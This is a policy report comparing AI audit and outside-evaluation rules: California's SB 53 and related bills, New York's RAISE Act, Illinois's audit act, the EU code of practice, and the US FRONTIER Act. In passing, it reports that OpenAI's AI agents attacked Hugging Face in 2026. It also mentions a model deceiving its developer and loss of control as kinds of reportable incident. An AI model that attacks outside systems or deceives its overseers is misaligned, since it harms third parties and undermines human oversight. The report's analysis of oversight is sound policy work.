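Illinois is the only state that requires frontier AI developers to hire an outside auditor. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. California and New York had already regulated frontier models, but their laws rely on developers' disclosures. In September 2026, California also passed two laws about who may audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

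### How California's SB 53 lost its audits

Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out the recommendations of the expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. His early July 2025 text did not require audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added a requirement, according to its analysis for a 16 July hearing, *SB 53* (2025). Large developers would have had to have a third party audit each year whether they followed their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow.

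Amendments of 5 September removed the clause after about seven weeks. They also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The only explanation in the committee's second analysis of *SB 53* (2025) is that the changes were made "to address opposition concerns". Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, said lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

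The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association still wanted changes to SB 53 after it was amended. In a letter about another bill, AB 1405, these three trade groups and a fourth, TechCA, called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the letter.

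That was a fair description, and Brundage and colleagues found much the same at the end of 2025. But it was a poor reason to delete a duty that would not take effect for more than four years. The trade groups were also opposing AB 1405, which would have begun setting rules for auditors. The industry is unlikely to grow if legislators won't require audits until there are auditors, because auditors wait for customers before setting up in business.

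### What California and New York require instead

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models inside the company.

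SB 53 does not require outside evaluation. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, and its report on each model must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators.

The July text of SB 53 required much more disclosure. According to the committee's July analysis, a developer would have had to publish the results of any risk assessment by a third party it had hired, and to disclose how much access the evaluators had before release, how long they had it, whether they were independent, and what limits the developer placed on their work or public statements. SB 53 therefore lost its audits and most of the information that would have helped outsiders tell thorough voluntary evaluations from cursory ones.

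SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer has followed its framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that skipped a promised test and claimed to have run it would probably be breaking the law, but the state would have trouble finding out unless an employee reported it. The law protects employees who do, but only those whose job involves dealing with the risk of serious safety incidents. The September amendments removed protection for contractors.

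New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties closely resemble those in California's law, and neither law requires an audit, according to the law firm Cooley. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), New York allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, compared with $1 million in California, but its act has no whistleblower protections. Without them, New York is less likely than California to discover a dishonest report, even though it can punish one more heavily.

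### How SB 53 has worked so far

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, examines how California should implement SB 53. Under the law, it says, the state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report calls the law "a critical first step" and concludes that California will need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents.

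This account somewhat overstates how much officials can check. SB 53 gives them summaries and incident reports, but no right to inspect a developer's test records or use its models. Several people who worked on the report know the law well but are not neutral judges of it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group whose advice shaped SB 53 and now works at Anthropic, and Michael Chen now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

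The law's incident reporting was tested early, in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), from the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, says it is unclear whether this attack, or any other incident of the past year, was serious enough for the law to require a report. The companies voluntarily disclosed much of what the public knows about these incidents.

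The doubt comes partly from the September 2025 amendments. Under the July text, losing control of a model counted as a reportable incident if it caused death, injury, financial loss or property damage. Under the final text, it counts only if it causes death or injury. An attack that damages another company's computers could still qualify in other ways, for example if the model deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but that is much harder to establish.

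### What the Illinois audit covers

The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, requires an annual audit for developers with revenue above $500 million. The act copies most of the California and New York rules, including the 10^26 threshold, and adds the audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both supported it.

Summaries of the act give different dates because its duties start at different times. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) has the clearest account. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, when the whistleblower rules start and developers must file a disclosure statement with the state. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028. Cooley gives 2028 as the start of the whole law, which appears to be a mistake, but adds that a company that grows large enough later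 gets 90 days before it needs an auditor. The first public audit reports will probably appear some months into 2028, unless Congress overrides state AI laws before then.

DLA Piper describes the audit as a check of compliance with the section of the act on frontier AI frameworks, while Cooley describes it as covering the whole act. DLA Piper's reading follows the statute's wording more closely. The California committee's analysis of SB 813 lists what the auditor's report must contain, based on the bill that Illinois legislators sent to Pritzker:

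- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real power;
- the names of the people who did the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and how the auditor manages such conflicts;
- the methods used and the kind of information reviewed;
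- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The item on methods may be the most useful to outsiders, because it should show whether the auditor read the original test logs or only the company's summary.

The auditor examines the company, although DLA Piper calls these "third-party audits of AI models" in its headline. Nothing on the list requires the auditor to test a model. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but, as under SB 1047, people could dispute whether a model counts as "material".

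The biggest weakness is that developers write the frameworks that auditors will judge them against. An auditor should report a developer that promised ten attempts at each hacking task and made one, but a developer that promised only one attempt would pass. SB 1047 would have let the auditor object that one attempt fell short of reasonable care. The Illinois framework must cover subjects such as thresholds for catastrophic risk and the security of model weights, but DLA Piper notes that all three state laws focus on transparency and reporting rather than on restricting what developers build or release.

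An audit of this kind is still worth having because it ends sole reliance on self-reporting and makes public promises riskier to break. Developers may respond by making vaguer promises, so readers of the audit reports will need to watch whether frameworks become less specific from year to year.

### Who audits in Illinois, and who sees the result

The developer chooses its own auditor. The act requires the auditor to have expertise and rules out specified conflicts of interest, but does not set up a state body to approve auditors. Auditors must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules and "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices".

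In accounting, that phrase refers to detailed rules that auditors have applied for decades. AI has no equivalent, so the first auditors will have to borrow from accounting and computer security and work out the rest themselves. Two competent firms could reasonably disagree about what counts as a material deviation, and developers can then hire the more lenient one.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must also send the report to the state's Attorney General and its emergency management agency. The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

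According to DLA Piper, state officials also get the redacted version, and the act gives them no explicit right to the full text. This is weaker than SB 1047, which would have let California's Attorney General request an unredacted report. Illinois officials who suspect that a company has redacted an embarrassing finding may have to go to court. The unredacted report should still exist, because the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

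The maximum fine is $1 million for an initial violation and $3 million for a repeat. Even for the smallest company that needs an audit, with revenue just above $500 million, these are about 0.2 and 0.6 percent of annual revenue. A bad report could harm a company more than the fines. Cooley warns clients that audit findings may become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, or "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege before the first audit. This is ordinary legal advice, but it could make auditors' work harder, because a company that discusses its safety failures mainly through its lawyers may claim that some of the most informative documents are confidential.

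### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two linked laws about auditors, SB 813 by Senator Jerry McNerney and AB 1405 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan.

AB 1405 requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) describes such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

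An earlier version of the bill covered only audits that another state law required. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025), no such requirement existed then, so the registry would have had nothing to regulate. The final definition seems to include voluntary audits. If a developer hires a firm in 2029 to check its compliance with SB 53, the firm will probably have to register, even though SB 53 does not require the check. A research group that only measures how well a model can hack is probably not covered, because it does not assess a company's controls.

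The final law also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). As an example of such standards, the 2025 version barred auditors from having any financial interest in a client apart from the audit fee. An auditor could not take a job with a client within a year of auditing it, or audit a company that had employed the auditor in the previous year. Auditors had to describe their procedures in enough detail for others to judge them, and the agency had to publish that description and accept reports of misconduct. These rules are sensible and more specific than anything in SB 1047, but they would still have let the developer choose and pay its auditor.

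SB 813 deals with independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state recognises as able to assess AI systems and models. The bill has changed considerably since its original 2025 version, which would have given developers partial legal protection if such a body certified their model. A court would have presumed that the developer was not liable for harm the model caused unless the injured person showed otherwise.

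By July 2026 the bill no longer included that protection. It now proposed two levels of standards, one for meeting the minimum required by state law and one for going substantially beyond it. Verification organizations would be auditors with the skill to assess the higher level. Failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable.

Removing the legal protection was probably right, because a lenient certifier could have shielded a careless developer from legal claims by the people it harmed. But it also removed developers' best commercial reason to seek certification, though they may still want it to reassure customers.

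The July version had a new seven-member commission develop the standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law instead requires the Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to develop them, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The same article describes a Virginia law, HB 797, that orders a study of how the state could license verification organizations.

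Neither California law requires developers to be audited. Fox-Sowell refers to "California's new audit requirements", but these apply to auditors and the agency. OpenAI supported both bills, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate Californian system while national and international standards were still developing.

California's standards could eventually make up for what the Illinois act leaves out, since auditors working in both states would have little reason to keep two sets of procedures. But California's registry may not open until a year after the Illinois audits begin, and Illinois developers will not have to use auditors listed on it.

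### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026 Bauer-Kahan introduced a much stronger bill in California, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (AB 1). Under the bill, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside the largest developers. US bank regulators similarly base examiners at the largest banks.

The arrangement would stop developers from picking a friendly assessor, which the Illinois act still lets them do. Evaluators who work inside a company all year should also notice more than an auditor who visits once. For instance, they might see that testers had run out of time before a release, while the problem could still be fixed. Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may come to share their outlook, so the state would need to rotate them.

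AB 1 would also change which developers count as large. SB 53 and the Illinois act use revenue, so a company that has raised billions from investors but sells very little can avoid their strictest duties. AB 1 instead uses spending of more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. It would also lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the present figure, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

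Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them, and report serious incidents within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one.

| | Who is covered | Audit duty | Start | Who approves the auditor | What developers publish |
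|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Frontier developers; most duties need revenue over $500 million | None | 1 January 2026 | Not applicable | Framework and a report on each model |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of frontier models active in the state | None | 1 January 2027 | Not applicable | Framework and a report on each model |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Frontier developers; audits need revenue over $500 million | Annual independent audit | Law: 1 January 2027; audits: 1 January 2028 | No state approval; the developer chooses, within conflict rules | As above, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report |
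| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | AI auditors | None for developers | Registry by 1 January 2029 | The state registers auditors and recognises verification organizations | Nothing new |
| ASSURE Act (California bill) | Frontier developers; evaluators need research spending over $100 million a year | Evaluators inside the company | Not law | The state assigns evaluators | Framework and risk reports |

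The ASSURE Act is still a bill. Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote a guide to SB 1047 as thezvi, strongly endorses it and expects it to pass in similar form. Its backers include California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and the Speaker of the Assembly, who is a co-author. Individual researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also welcomed it, although that does not commit their employers.

California's record is a reason for caution about that forecast. In 2025 alone, at least four bills there had an independent audit provision in an early version and later lost it: SB 53, two bills on companion chatbots, and one on bias in health-care AI.

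## What outside evaluation does the EU code of practice require?

A developer that signs the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commits to having outsiders test its most capable models before release, with two exemptions. These evaluators have no duty to examine the company's conduct, unlike the Illinois auditors, who examine conduct and need not use the model.

### How the code relates to the law

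The code builds on the EU's AI Act, which is binding in all 27 member states. Article 55 applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models and could spread widely across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US order. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, these developers have had to evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, since 2 August 2025.

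The article does not require the testers to come from outside the company. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, part of the Act's preamble, comes closer by mentioning "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. A developer could reasonably conclude from the Act alone that its own staff may do all the testing.

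The code goes further, but it is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that companies that sign the code can show they comply with the Act by following it, which should give them less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that does not sign must still obey Article 55 and prove its compliance another way.

Only the safety and security chapter, one of the code's three, deals with outside evaluators, and it covers only models with systemic risk. The independent experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it.

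### What a developer must arrange

The main rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the chapter (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), is that a developer must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model, in addition to running its own tests. They test it as part of the full risk assessment required before the developer puts the model on the EU market, and again if, for example, the model's abilities change materially.

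The rule applies separately to each systemic risk. Every developer must consider four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. A firm that tests well for hacking may lack expertise in biological weapons, so a developer may need several evaluators for one model.

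An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and if the developer does not control its conclusions. The definition does not forbid payment. A laboratory that earns 5 percent of its income from a developer could probably qualify, and one that earns 80 percent probably could not, but the code doesn't specify a limit.

To be adequately qualified, an evaluator needs:

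- significant expertise in the risk in question, with skill and experience in testing models;
- suitable protection for sensitive information;
- an agreement to keep commercial secrets, if it needs to see any.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is trying to make these conditions more precise. In July 2026, it presented a proposed scoring system for evaluators' qualifications and independence to experts from 19 organisations. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the experts were mostly positive but raised some concerns and suggested improvements to the criteria for financial and management independence.

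### What evaluators receive

Developers must give outside evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources, as set out in Appendix 3.4. Access includes, where appropriate, the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It can also include the model's written reasoning and its internal workings, such as the intermediate numbers it computes. Evaluators should also get relevant background information, such as the model's standing instructions, details of its training data and earlier test results.

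The code gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most risks and methods. It also calls for enough computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and for engineering help to find software faults that might make the model look weaker than it is. The US and UK institutes had trouble with such faults when they tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024. The developer may not store or analyse test runs without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests.

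*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. The objection is a little harsh, given the code's examples, but the developer initially decides which of them are appropriate. A developer could give an evaluator four weeks with the ordinary public version and argue that the risk did not justify more.

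The code is stricter about the quality of the tests. Evaluators and the developer's own teams must use state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. If an attacker could easily try ten times, a test that allows only one attempt is hard to defend. The 2023 US order had no such requirement.

### When a developer can do without outsiders

A developer can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a safe reference model. The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have been through the code's full risk assessment, with its risks judged acceptable and a report sent to the AI Office. The developer must also know the reference model well, which the code assumes if the developer built it, and have no other reason to think the reference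 model's risks are unacceptable.

The developer then compares the two models. The new one qualifies if:

- the developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm;
- it scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, ignoring negligible errors and minor gains that do not materially increase the risk;
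- there are no known differences in its abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and no other grounds to believe the risk is greater.

The route for older models leaves a gap, because it does not require that anyone outside the developer ever tested them. This gap probably matters little for new frontier models, which easily outscore those of early 2025. It matters more for small models, because some could qualify by comparison with a model that only its developer had examined.

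The other exemption applies when a developer cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it found. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. For a model close to the developer's own danger threshold, this could mean adding safeguards or postponing the release.

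This exemption was sensible in 2025, when few organisations could do the work, but a developer could abuse it by offering low fees or unreasonable terms and then reporting that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office has some protection because the developer must justify using either exemption in its report. The Office also chose the organisations for its July workshop partly for their experience of evaluating such models, so it can ask them whether a developer's search was serious.

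### A new flagship model

A developer that wants to release a new flagship model in the EU on 1 December 2026 could not use the comparison exemption if the model outscored all of the company's earlier ones.

On 1 September the developer publishes a call for evaluators who can test for hacking. The call closes on 28 September, after 20 business days, and the developer appoints a security firm. From 12 October to 6 November the firm has a version of the model without safeguards. The developer's own testers had given the model one attempt at each task, and it solved 20 percent of them. The firm allows ten attempts at each task, and the model solves 89 percent of them at least once.

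The developer's safety framework must define measurable levels of risk. Suppose the developer classifies a model as dangerous under its framework if the model can solve more than half of these tasks. The developer now has to add safeguards and reassess the model, or hold it back. If the developer decides in late November that the new safeguards are good enough, it can release the model on time, even if the security firm disagrees.

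The developer's report to the AI Office must include all the test results relevant to the risk, how the testers elicited them, what access the outside firm had, why the developer chose that firm, and whether and how the firm's findings affected the decision. It must also contain at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for many more. The developer must include the firm's own report too, if one is available and existing confidentiality agreements allow it.

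Under the 2023 US order, officials might have seen only the 20 percent figure. Under the EU code, they should see both figures and the reason for the difference, although perhaps not before the model's release. The developer must normally submit the report by the day of release. A developer that the Office considers to be acting in good faith can submit a shorter interim report by then and the full report up to 15 business days later.

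### A smaller successor

Three months later the same developer wants to release a smaller, cheaper model without hiring evaluators again. The developer uses the flagship as its reference model and runs the benchmarks. The figures in this example are invented.

| Benchmark | Flagship | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 82% | 74% |
| Biological weapons | 61% | 48% |
| Manipulation | 55% | 50% |
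| Loss of control | 40% | 33% |
| Hacking | 44% | 47% |

The developer has a good case for three of the four risks. The fourth is hacking, where the smaller model scores three percentage points higher, perhaps because its training included more computer code. The developer would have to argue that this difference is negligible or adds no material risk.

If the hacking benchmark has 200 tasks, the standard error of a score near 45 percent is:

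√(0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.035

The difference is 3.5 points, which could easily be due to chance, but the benchmark could just as easily have missed a real improvement of several points. The code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors, so evidence this unclear should count against the developer. The reasonable course is to hire an evaluator for the hacking risk and claim the exemption for the other three risks.

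The answer changes if the developer publishes the smaller model's weights but kept the flagship's private. Anyone could then remove the smaller model's safeguards, and the developer could not withdraw it. Publishing the weights therefore creates a different way for harm to occur and a material difference in safeguards, so the smaller model could fail the comparison even if it scored lower on every benchmark.

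Small improvements could also add up. If a developer dismisses a two-point gain as minor and then uses the new model as the reference for the next one, five releases could bring a ten-point gain without any outside test. The text does not clearly require developers to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested, but the AI Office could prevent this problem by insisting that they do.

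If a reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another or do the assessments it skipped. The smaller model can apparently stay on sale in the meantime, unless the developer has to conclude that its risks are no longer acceptable.

### Researchers after release

Measure 3.5, in the main text, covers outside testing once a model is on the market. It is separate from Appendix 3.5, which covers testing before release. Developers must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning where available, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Models that pass the comparison test are exempt from this measure too.

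Developers choose these researchers but must publish the selection criteria. The researchers get stronger protection than most outside testers have had. The developer may not train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against them for publishing. It generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, but it can in exceptional cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. The researchers must follow the developer's published rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and they may not deliberately disrupt the service or use their findings to threaten anyone.

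A researcher who discovers in March that users can remove a model's safeguards could therefore normally publish by the end of April. Research after launch is valuable because researchers can investigate anything that looks odd, while testers hired before launch have a few weeks and a fixed assignment.

### How the wording came about

The phrases "adequate", "appropriate" and "early search efforts" leave much open to dispute, partly by design. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. It left out numerical performance indicators in favour of sharper reporting duties, and said readers should not expect such indicators in the final version. That version has ten commitments for these models and no numerical indicators. A developer therefore does not have to hire a set number of evaluators, but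 must explain its choices to the AI Office.

Nearly 1,000 participants took part in the drafting, according to Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chairs and vice-chairs said the code was a product of feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and cited "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints". They did not list the constraints, but the Act itself is an obvious one. Meta, which publicly refused to sign in July 2025, complained that the code went far beyond the Act. That complaint has merit on outside evaluation, since the recital treats internal and external testing as alternatives.

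The AI Office, by contrast, calls outside evaluators a "key element" of assessing systemic risks and traces this to Article 55, with the code supplying the details. If the Office holds to that reading, companies that have not signed the code will struggle to rely on internal tests alone. A court may eventually have to decide whether Article 55 supports the Office's reading.

### Why this is not an audit

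Suppose a developer's framework promises that a senior risk officer will review every test before release, but the officer reviews none. An outside evaluator could evaluate the model thoroughly without learning of this, because Appendix 3.5 covers only the model's abilities, tendencies and effects. An auditor would check that the reviews took place by asking for the officer's signature.

The code leaves most of that checking to the developer. At least once a year after a release, the developer must assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, and must record any lapses and the reasons for them. The code does not require an outside evaluator for this assessment.

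Measure 8.1 comes closest to an audit. It requires someone to assure the company's board, or a similar independent body, that the company is handling systemic risk adequately. The assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external, and third-party auditors have a role only "if available". The measure is part of Commitment 8, which covers responsibility for risk within a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies it as the part of that commitment that most needs clarification, and offers developers a checklist for it. Even a thorough outside audit under the measure would go to the company's own board, and the code does not require the company to publish it.

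The code has a similar rule for computer security. A developer needs regular independent security reviews only if its internal expertise is inadequate, so a company confident in its own experts can go without them.

### What the AI Office can do itself

The Office can fill part of this gap because its powers cover every developer in the EU market, including those that have not signed the code. Article 92 of the Act (European Commission, *Article 92*) allows the Office to evaluate a model to check whether its developer is complying, when the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, but it does not need the developer's consent.

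*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted on 20 July, gives it strong powers. The Commission can demand a model's source code and weights, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can make the developer switch off logs that would show what the testers were doing. It can appoint outside experts, and when judging their independence it must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market while it investigates an apparent breach.

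| | Evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5) | Researchers after release (Measure 3.5) | AI Office (Article 92) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the testers | The developer | The developer, using published criteria | The Commission |
| Whom it binds | Signatories | Signatories | All developers of general-purpose models in the EU |
| Model access | As appropriate, including the version with the fewest safeguards | The best version on sale and its least protected counterpart | Up to everything employees can use, including the weights |
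| Who sees the results | The developer and the AI Office | The public, if the researchers publish | The Commission |
| Can it examine company conduct? | No | No | Yes, to check compliance with the Act |

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models but does not require it to. A developer may therefore go years without an evaluation, whereas an annual audit takes place even when no one suspects a problem. The US AI Safety Institute had no such power, which would have let it test Google's closed models in 2024 without waiting for an agreement.

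### Who signed, and how enforcement has begun

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are small firms that may never train a model with systemic risk. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has accepted the rules on outside evaluators but must show in other ways that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

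The Commission could not enforce Article 55 during the first year it was binding. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, as planned, although the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The rules for certain high-risk AI systems, for example, will not apply until December 2027, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Hill adds that providers of models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

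The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Refusing a request for information can be enough to incur a fine. For a company with €10 billion in revenue, 3 percent is €300 million. Illinois can fine a repeat offender $3 million.

The Office is short of staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Days later, the Associated Press reported that 38 more people were joining the Office to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). The code's chairs had wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone, and thought that to get them the Commission would have to bring its pay and recruitment closer to those of the UK's institute.

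Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers before the Office, had found the Office's approach very cooperative until then.

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July had increased the pressure to do more. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news site Yicai. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that developers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even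 recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents before.

### What the public can see

The public has very little information about how well the outside evaluations are working. Developers send their full reports to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information. They are required to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment in general terms, but the code does not require it to name the evaluators or include their findings. If a model qualifies as similarly safe, its developer does not have to publish a summary.

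Outsiders therefore cannot count how often developers have used the exemptions. OpenAI has published an account of how its safety work fits the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but the company wrote that account about itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers' outside testing with the code's appendices. The AI Office could publish a yearly count of how many models outsiders had tested, and for which risks, with almost no work and without revealing secrets.

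The Office is also considering much closer outside scrutiny. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, announces an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. California's ASSURE Act would have the state assign such evaluators. The Office is still asking who should grade them, how long they should stay and when a developer could delay their reports.

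## What have Congress and the White House proposed or agreed on audits in 2026?

By early December 2026, Congress had not required audits of frontier models. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require them, but it went to committee in July and had not received a vote by early September. In a one-page White House agreement, six companies promised to hire outside auditors, with no penalty for breaking the promise.

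### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The bill began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it for comment in June. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* lists independent audits, security testing and transparency duties among the draft's provisions. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

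Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill was referred to two House committees that day, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action as of early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

As a statute, the bill could require audits directly, which the 2023 order probably could not.

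### Which developers would need an outside check

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) sorts developers into three tiers. Its financial thresholds cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies.

| Tier | Who is in it | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | None |
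| Large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Annual audit of compliance with its own safety framework |
| Very large frontier developer | As above, with revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | The annual audit, plus ongoing assessment by a licensed verification organization |

The federal bill's revenue test for an audit is far lower than Illinois's $500 million a year. A company that sells $20 million of AI services a year and spends heavily on research would need an auditor under the federal bill but not under the Illinois act. However, a developer must meet both the revenue and spending tests, so one that had raised $5 billion, spent it all on a secret model and sold nothing would not need an audit.

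The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could be trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and officials would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold to cover it.

### The annual audit

The audit for large developers closely resembles the Illinois one. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed its own published framework, and the report must contain almost the same items as the Illinois report. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

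The bill improves on Illinois's approach by giving a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks. If those requirements were demanding, developers could no longer make the audit easy by promising very little.

The bill would also give the auditor access to records, staff and "systems". "Systems" very probably includes the model, although the bill does not require the auditor to run any tests. California's SB 1047 provided access only to "materials", which left it unclear whether an auditor could use the model.

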